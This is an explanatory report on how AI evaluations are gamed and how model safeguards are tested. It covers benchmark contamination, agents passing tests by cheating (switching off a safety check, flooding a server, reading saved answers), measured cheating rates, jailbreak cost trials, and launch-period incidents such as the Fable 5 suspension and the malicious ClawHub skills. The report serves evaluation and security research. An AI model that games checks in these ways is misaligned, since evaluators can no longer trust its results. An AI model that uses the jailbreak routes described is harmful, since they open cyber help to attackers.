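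Outsiders can compare a model's results on old questions with its results on new ones of the same kind. Suppose it answers 80% of 500 old questions correctly and 70% of 500 new ones. The difference is about 3.7 standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it. With only 50 questions in each group, the same difference would be just over one standard error. An auditor also has to check that the new questions are not harder.

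*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions instead. If the order has no meaning and a model has never seen the test, it should be no more likely to give a high probability to the published order than to any other. The auditor compares the model's probability for the published order with its probabilities for, say, 99 random orders. The published order would have the highest probability by chance only 1% of the time. The method needs access to these probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

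A model can also find answers during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination. It can happen even if the test is newer than the model, because an agent with internet access may find a published solution, or somebody may have left the answer in the test environment.

### Passing without doing the task

Most tests of AI agents use a program to check the work, since people would be too slow. The program can only check a proxy for success. In a coding test, for example, an agent receives a bug report and changes the software, and the scoring program runs checks on the result. The agent gets the point if the checks pass, even if the bug remains.

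CAISI found several cases in its own records where models exploited this difference. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a safety check in some code failing under certain conditions, but it switched off the check. In a security test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with data instead, and the scoring program accepted the result because the server had stopped responding.

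Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for such weaknesses before any model took the test. They built an auditing agent called BenchJack, which examines how a test works, lists its flaws and tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. It may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular tests of coding, web browsing, computer use and other agent tasks, and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an earlier audit by a Berkeley team covered eight tests and got full marks on six.

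The most serious flaws were basic design mistakes that affected almost every question in a test. Some tests ran the agent and the scoring program in the same environment, so the agent could interfere with the scoring. Others relied on output that the agent could change, or left the correct answers where the agent could access them. Fixing a flaw usually stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack often found another when it re-examined the repaired tests. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

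These results show how many points deliberate cheating could gain. They don't mean that published scores are mostly fake, but Wang and colleagues cite one case where cheating clearly affected a published score. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on a well-known coding test, but the model had found about a quarter of its correct answers in the saved history of the software it was meant to repair. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

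### How often models cheat

Estimates of actual cheating vary widely. CAISI found few successful cases. On 40 security tasks, GPT-5 used an online solution three times and o3 once, and CAISI found no other model that did so. o4-mini passed five of 498 coding tasks by satisfying the checks without a proper fix. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. People confirmed the successful cases, but CAISI's review was otherwise automated and may have missed some.

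In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found much more cheating in 22 newer models. On average, they passed 41.5% of security tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of attempts ended in a pass gained by cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's findings, which amount to cheating in 0.3% of its records for similar tasks. The models and methods differed, so the gap doesn't mean that cheating became 50 times more common.

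The strictest instructions against cheating listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would count as failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some instructions than without any. These increases may be partly due to chance, because each of the 22 models tried each of the 23 tasks only once under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 attempts in total. An increase for one model could come from only one or two attempts.

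The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. One model reached outside its test environment. The paper found no clear relationship between cheating and general ability, and suggests that training methods explain much of the difference between models.

Cheating can make a test almost useless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, using the same measure of task length on which the jailbreak formula's doubling times are based. The model had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model with its standard set-up. The estimated task length was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, as it normally does in METR's tests, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's rate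 of one doubling every 131 days.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could, so neither estimate is a clean measure of ability. METR also excluded the runs with cheating, which gave an estimate of 71 hours (95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) but removed all the data for several of the long tasks. Long tasks have a large effect on the estimate, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

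METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Because the outside test had failed, METR had to rely more on OpenAI, basing this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's published account. METR says that these teams checked the account for confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result.

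The largest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

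Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so two models from the same company can differ by a factor of almost eight. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These averages don't show whether a model cheats in many scenarios or only a few. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. Only the first would be safe to use for most work, because the second could cheat at any time.

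Some models show signs of detecting tests, so a low cheating rate during testing may not hold in ordinary use.

### Making tests harder to game

Keeping test questions private reduces leaks into training data, which is why Gray Swan does it. But a developer that runs its own model can still see each question when an evaluator sends it. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is fair, and it doesn't fix a bad scoring program. CAISI had not published the version of the security test in which GPT-4o flooded the server.

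Auditing the scoring program deals with that problem more directly. Wang and colleagues offer test makers a list of 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can reach the answers or the scorer. They also had BenchJack repeatedly attack four of the better-designed tests while another agent repaired them. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks remained exploitable, and two of the tests had no exploitable tasks left. These results cover only the tricks BenchJack could find, and a better attacker might find more. Tests that let the agent and the scorer share an environment usually need a new design.

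Evaluators can also read the records of what a model did. AISI does this by hand for all the ability tests it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results. Asking the models whether they cheated is less reliable, because they often failed to admit it. But reading the records takes time, and evaluators may have little time before a release.

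For public rankings, Singh and colleagues recommend that operators publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. If the versions are equally good, the best score among three is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 among 27, the number Meta tested. Operators could remove this error by letting developers choose a version using one set of votes and calculating its published score from a new set.

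Repeated trials make all these results less dependent on luck. Quadrupling the number of independent runs halves the standard error, and several attempts at the same task help show whether a model cheats habitually or cheated only once. Gray Swan repeats each variant of its scenarios five times, according to Faisal. But repetition can't correct a scoring program that accepts the wrong behaviour. If an agent can pass every task by switching off a check, it will score 100% however many times the evaluator runs the test.

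## Timed and priced trials of model safeguards

A model that refuses almost every harmful request may still comply if someone keeps trying. Safeguard testers therefore measure how much effort a successful attack takes. They choose a fixed set of requests that the model should refuse and set a threshold for success, such as getting help with three quarters of them. Then they search for a jailbreak that reaches the threshold and record the hours or money they spent.

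The threshold matters because one harmful answer is rarely enough for an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that AI gives an attacker meaningful help with hacking only over dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If a jailbreak had an independent 95% chance of working on each exchange, it would work on 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time. An attacker can often retry a failed step, but each retry gives the developer another chance to notice.

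### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tried to break, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report compares attacks on two models released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. On the earlier model, an expert used a publicly known weakness and in ten minutes got answers to 98% of the requests. The later model took more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, which got answers to 89%.

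Two search times are weak evidence of a trend, because luck affects how long a search takes. If each figure came from a single search with a constant chance of success per minute, one search would take at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time, even if the two models were equally hard to break. Davies, who calls time a "pretty rough metric", also said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. Seven hours of the team's work in 2025 may therefore have produced a stronger attack than seven hours would have a year earlier, in which case the figures understate the progress in defences.

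The institute also found large differences between models and between kinds of request.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with public weights compared with a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

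The largest gap, a factor of 30, is within a single model. Developers build some filters for only one kind of misuse, and they can block requests more freely in areas with few legitimate uses. Most criminals who want money have little use for biological weapons, so the seven-hour figure probably overstates the difficulty they face.

### GPT-5.6 before its release

The institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's release in July 2026, and OpenAI made fixes between rounds. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

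These testers could read OpenAI's exact policy, follow the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and see at once which messages the filters had flagged. An equally skilled outsider, such as a criminal, would not have this help and would probably need longer. Four private testing organisations had similar access and worked for more than a month. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

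OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%, and after further fixes, 0%. OpenAI thus stopped this jailbreak, but the institute's repeated successes are better evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

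Cybersecurity may be harder to police than biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of risky biology cases but only 80.6% of risky cyber cases.

### What $58 buys

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures in dollars how well model safeguards resist attack. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026 with several hundred thousand prompts. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 that an experienced tester chose.

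Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per area, because running every attack on every request would have been too expensive. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of these in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
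|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards alone. Its claim that $58 is enough to get harmful information in every area is overstated, because the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models.

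The averages divide FAR.AI's total spending on a model by the number of jailbreaks it found. Most attackers need only one, and many of the jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests one candidate at a time, screens out weak ones cheaply and stops at the first universal jailbreak. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, that attacker would spend $206, compared with the average of $24. Without the screening, the cost would be $954.

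All three sums are small, but the gap between models depends on the method used. The $14,000 figure (more exactly $14,200) comes from the second method. Dividing it by $24, which comes from a different method, suggests that the strongest models are almost 600 times as expensive to break in the cyber area. When the same method is used for both, they are at least 69 times as expensive.

### What "none found" means

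The $14,200 is a lower bound, calculated with the same arithmetic as the trigger tests described earlier. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many attacks without success, the bound would have doubled, although the models would have been no safer.

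Models with the same bound can therefore differ greatly in strength. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the older Claude Opus 4.8, yet Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded against that model 56.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for Fable 5, according to SC Media. The tasks were mostly simple hacking tasks, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

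FAR.AI and the UK institute got different results for OpenAI's models, but they can both be right, because cheap automated attacks fail against these models while experts with inside information succeed within hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the model's answers, because adaptive searches would have cost too much at this scale. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it also found one in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied.

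There is less evidence on skilled outsiders. SecurityWeek reported that bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5 before its release and found no universal jailbreak. If participants found such jailbreaks at a constant rate and reported every one, 1,000 hours without a report would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after the model's suspension in June, so the two trials may also have tested different safeguards.

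FAR.AI's trial probably missed some jailbreaks because of its automated grading. Timm and colleagues compared the grading with human judgements of 600 answers and found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, and a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't be spread quite evenly, because ten expert-chosen attacks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks in the random search is weaker evidence of good protection than it appears.

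### Who would pay these prices

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover only the cost of querying the model, not the work of building the toolkit or the cost of replacing banned accounts, so a beginner would pay more. An expert would probably pay less. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the attacks an expert chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to either model, and doing so might have raised the rates further.

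These are not market prices either. A seller could charge for what the jailbreak lets a buyer do, and a buyer would pay less if the developer was likely to block it within days. Timm and colleagues graded whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, which would matter a great deal to a buyer.

### Newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on tests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, but a refusal rate on OpenAI's test set can't be converted into the hours or dollars an attacker would need to jailbreak the model.

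A newer model isn't always safer. FAR.AI's random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. The expert-chosen attacks yielded no universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5, down from ten in Grok 4.3, but about as many or more in each of the other areas.

Developers also lack a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic pointed out when it proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and reflects how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities and across how many tasks, according to SecurityBrief UK. Without a shared scale, Anthropic's finding of no "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1 is hard to compare with another company's finding of no universal jailbreak.

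### Attackers can switch models

A criminal who can't break one model can try another. The cost of getting help with a task is therefore

C(task) = the lowest cᵢ among the models that can do the task,

where cᵢ is the cost of breaking model i. If all four models in FAR.AI's trial can do the task, C is about $58, even if Anthropic makes Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break. If only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can do it, C is more than $14,000. Strong safeguards on one model protect only what weaker-guarded models can't yet do.

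That advantage seems to be shrinking. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, reported in July that different developers' leading models scored about 38% to 53% on its measure of ability. Their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. In August, F5 Labs' separate ranking placed Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI's results.

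Switching also makes attackers harder to catch. A developer can ban an account after repeated suspicious requests, but someone who makes a few attempts at each of four companies may not stand out at any of them.

FAR.AI left out models with public weights. Anyone with a copy of such a model can cheaply remove its refusal training and run it without filters or monitoring, and the developer can't repair copies that other people hold. Removing dangerous material from the data before training might help by keeping the model from learning the harmful skill, but the AI Security Institute considers it unclear how well this works in practice.

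In December 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap still holds, someone who can't break a closed model today could get similar abilities from an open one within a year. Safeguards on closed models can still delay misuse, and the institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders can, for instance, use the same abilities to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them.

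### Jailbreaks that testers never see

A trial records only what its testers find, so every result above would be the same whether or not an intelligence agency had a secret jailbreak for Fable 5.

Developers could estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered by comparing what independent teams find. Suppose two teams each find 20 jailbreaks, and 10 appear on both lists. If the searches were independent and all the jailbreaks equally easy to find, there would be about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 in total, 10 of which neither team had found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But some jailbreaks are harder to find than others, and teams tend to find the same easy ones, so the true number would probably be higher.

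Attackers have little reason to save jailbreaks they can easily replace, so any they keep secret are more likely to target a model like Fable 5 than Grok 4.5.

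## Cases from the first weeks after a commercial release

On release day, the group of people who can attack a model grows from a few teams of testers to everyone with an account. Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If only 10,000 people each spent half an hour trying to get around a new model's safeguards, they would spend 5,000 hours in a day, about as long as OpenAI's internal and external testers spent on GPT-5 before its release.

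A release also brings news coverage, which gives hobbyists and security companies a reason to quickly publish ways to bypass a famous new model's protections. Many people want to try the product but don't yet know its exact name, who publishes it or which add-ons are genuine. Other developers quickly release tools that work with it, and a criminal's fake is hard to spot among them.

### The honeymoon in ordinary software

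In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith (2010) studied up to a decade of records on popular operating systems, servers and user programs. They measured how long after each version's release someone disclosed its first security flaw. This was usually longer than the time between the first and second flaws. They called this the honeymoon effect.

The effect is surprising because the two waits would be equal on average if flaws came to light at a constant rate, and the first would be shorter if people found the easiest flaws first. Clark and colleagues attribute it to attackers' need to learn how a program works before they can find its flaws. In this early period, attackers' familiarity with the code mattered more than its quality. Code reused from older versions led to faster discoveries because attackers already knew it.

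An attacker has much less to learn about a new chatbot than about other new software. Chatbots take requests in ordinary language, so the attacker can try old techniques on a new one within minutes. Clark and colleagues' explanation therefore predicts little or no honeymoon for chatbots, even though it was based on software that often had one.

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company took it offline within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of them had told it to repeat their words. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group, which had no obvious motive except amusement.

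GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a new kind of safety training, and at least three groups said they had broken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. By adapting known techniques, the security company NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail in three messages, and its competitor Tenable got them in four. A third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model's security at 2.4% without added safety instructions and 43.4% with basic ones.

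The 5,000 hours of testing may have prevented answers much more dangerous than instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which are easy to find elsewhere. The first success also comes sooner when more people try. Suppose one team would need 100 hours on average to break a model, with a constant chance of success per hour. If 100 such teams start at the same time, the first success comes after one hour on average. A famous model attracts more attempts, so it can be broken sooner than an obscure one with weaker safeguards.

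### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, its first "Mythos-class" model for the general public, on 9 June 2026. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release (Fortune, 2026). The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, and the same was true of the later 5.1 versions.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened requests and answers for harmful cybersecurity content. When the classifiers flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. The classifiers also blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got slightly past them would usually reach only low-risk material.

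The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after launch, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what appeared to be the model's internal instructions. The security writer Bruce Schneier accepted the claim, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

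Anthropic disagreed, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers came from another model and that the rest contained only public information. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the word means getting past any safeguard or getting dangerous help.

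The claim that led to the shutdown came from researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request, and Willison (2026) quotes her description of the tests. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems. They then asked it to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

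Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune's sources. The Decoder cites reports that executives of other technology companies also raised concerns.

The government feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to access the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) also mentions worries about Chinese access to Mythos. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls (Fortune, 2026).

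Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The think tank CNAS called this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

### Was the bypass serious?

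Anthropic complied but objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all releases by leading developers, since every safeguard in the industry has some gaps.

Its best evidence was a comparison with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so an attacker would have gained nothing from these particular answers.

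In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Moussouris said that the response seemed far out of proportion to the report and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order.

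The letter contradicts Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. If the letter is right, Fable 5 had few special abilities to protect. But if Anthropic is right, it matters a great deal whether the same technique would also have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy, but it doesn't show whether the same approach would work on hard ones. It also doesn't show that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, although Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* suggests it does, because flaws that weaker models also find can't show whether the model is better than they are.

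A finding from before the release was arguably more worrying. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably worked on a limited range of requests. Still, an attack that carries over to long tasks sounds more useful to a criminal than a way of getting code repaired.

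### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the set included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

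A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, Anthropic says that the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and 100 attempts would leave a conspicuous trail. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate such patterns.

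Tom's Hardware makes the stronger criticism that the classifier recognises one known technique and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so it does nothing about techniques that nobody has reported. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and opened a programme for reporting them on the bug-bounty site HackerOne.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government attached conditions, and Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

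Also at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. A staged release gives a developer time to fix problems before the public gets access. But vetted partners are unlikely to behave like the public, so some jailbreaks may still be discovered only after the full release.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft of its severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four things:

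- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can find or obtain it

The scores add up to an overall level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak helps the attacker no more than existing tools do, the scoring stops at CJS-0, the lowest level.

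On this scale, the dispute over Amazon's finding is about whether the technique gave attackers any extra ability. It would probably score high on ease of discovery, because asking a coding assistant to fix code is an ordinary request. But this score and the other two count only if the technique gave attackers at least a little more ability than they already had. If weaker models can do everything it unlocked, as Anthropic found, it is a CJS-0.

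The comparison with existing tools also makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Someone with a jailbreak for one particular model therefore has a reason to use it soon after the release, before other models catch up. The opposite incentive, to save a jailbreak for later, applies only if it will also work on more capable models.

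CNAS proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks four days before Anthropic announced its own. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people can get hold of the technique. The fourth is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agent tasks, which would have separated the UK institute's finding from many simpler ones. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models. This would address a weakness of Anthropic's approach, since a developer has an interest in giving its own model's jailbreaks a low score.

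The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives developers and governments a shared way to rate software security flaws. Anthropic modelled its proposal for rating AI jailbreaks on CVSS, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a CVSS-style system in November 2026, which grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A jailbreak is harder to rate than a software flaw because its effects depend on what the user asks for, and nobody can test every request.

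### Fake products and malicious add-ons

Criminals can profit from a launch without defeating any safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025, and it became famous within days. On 29 January somebody uploaded two packages with names resembling DeepSeek's to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The packages were disguised as tools for using DeepSeek's models, but they stole information about the user's computer and its environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. The security company Positive Technologies reported them, and PyPI removed them after about 200 downloads, some of which may have come from automated systems rather than victims.

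This trick, known as typosquatting, is much older than chatbots. It works well after a launch because many developers are installing the product for the first time and have no previous version to compare it with.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and manage a user's accounts, gave criminals a better opportunity. It appeared under another name in November 2025 and became very popular in late January 2026. It also changed its name twice within a few days, which made the genuine project harder to recognise. Users could extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

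In early February, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked on ClawHub, or about 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Many of the skills looked useful but told users to first install an extra component, which was malware that stole passwords and other data. Because users followed these instructions themselves, the attackers didn't need to jailbreak a model or use prompt injection.

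The number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one attacker can upload hundreds of nearly identical skills that hardly anybody installs. But the number does show how easy the attack was to repeat, which helps explain why it appeared so quickly.

### How long the first attacks took

| Product | Release date | First bypass by researchers | First known criminal use |
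|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | None needed: ordinary users got abusive posts within a day | None known |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Late January 2025, about a week later | 29 January 2025: fake packages, nine days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Within a day | No known date |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Late January 2026: a harmless test skill on ClawHub | Late January 2026: malicious skills |
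| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | By 11 June 2026, though its severity is disputed | None known from the first three days |

The last column lists different kinds of crime. The fake DeepSeek packages exploited the company's name, and the ClawHub skills exploited OpenClaw's marketplace. Neither attack required a flaw in a language model. Both fit the earlier prediction that people who want money will target add-ons and packages first and reuse old methods while those still work.

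The OpenClaw case also suggests that popularity matters more to criminals than the release date. The malicious skills appeared about two months after the first release but within days of the surge in users. For most commercial models, the release and the surge are too close together to separate their effects. One case can't establish the pattern, but it is plausible because a fake is no use to criminals until people are looking for the real product.

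None of these cases shows a criminal using a saved jailbreak at launch. The GPT-5 attacks adapted known techniques, and the Amazon attack began with a routine programming request. This is only weak evidence against hoarding, because people who hoard jailbreaks keep them secret.

### Releases that nobody writes about

These cases were recorded because they attracted attention, so they can't show how often new products are attacked. Suppose 200 models are released in a year and known techniques would break every one of them on the first day. If researchers test only the ten most famous, the record will contain ten broken models and nothing about the other 190, just as it would if those 190 were secure.

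The response to a finding also depends on who reports it. Amazon's report reached the White House within two days of Fable 5's launch, whereas xAI sent Barton-Cooper an automated reply to a report of a universal jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests many leading models before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers still dispute the severity of its reports and decide alone when to fix anything. Researchers without such contacts may give up, and then the public never hears about the jailbreak.

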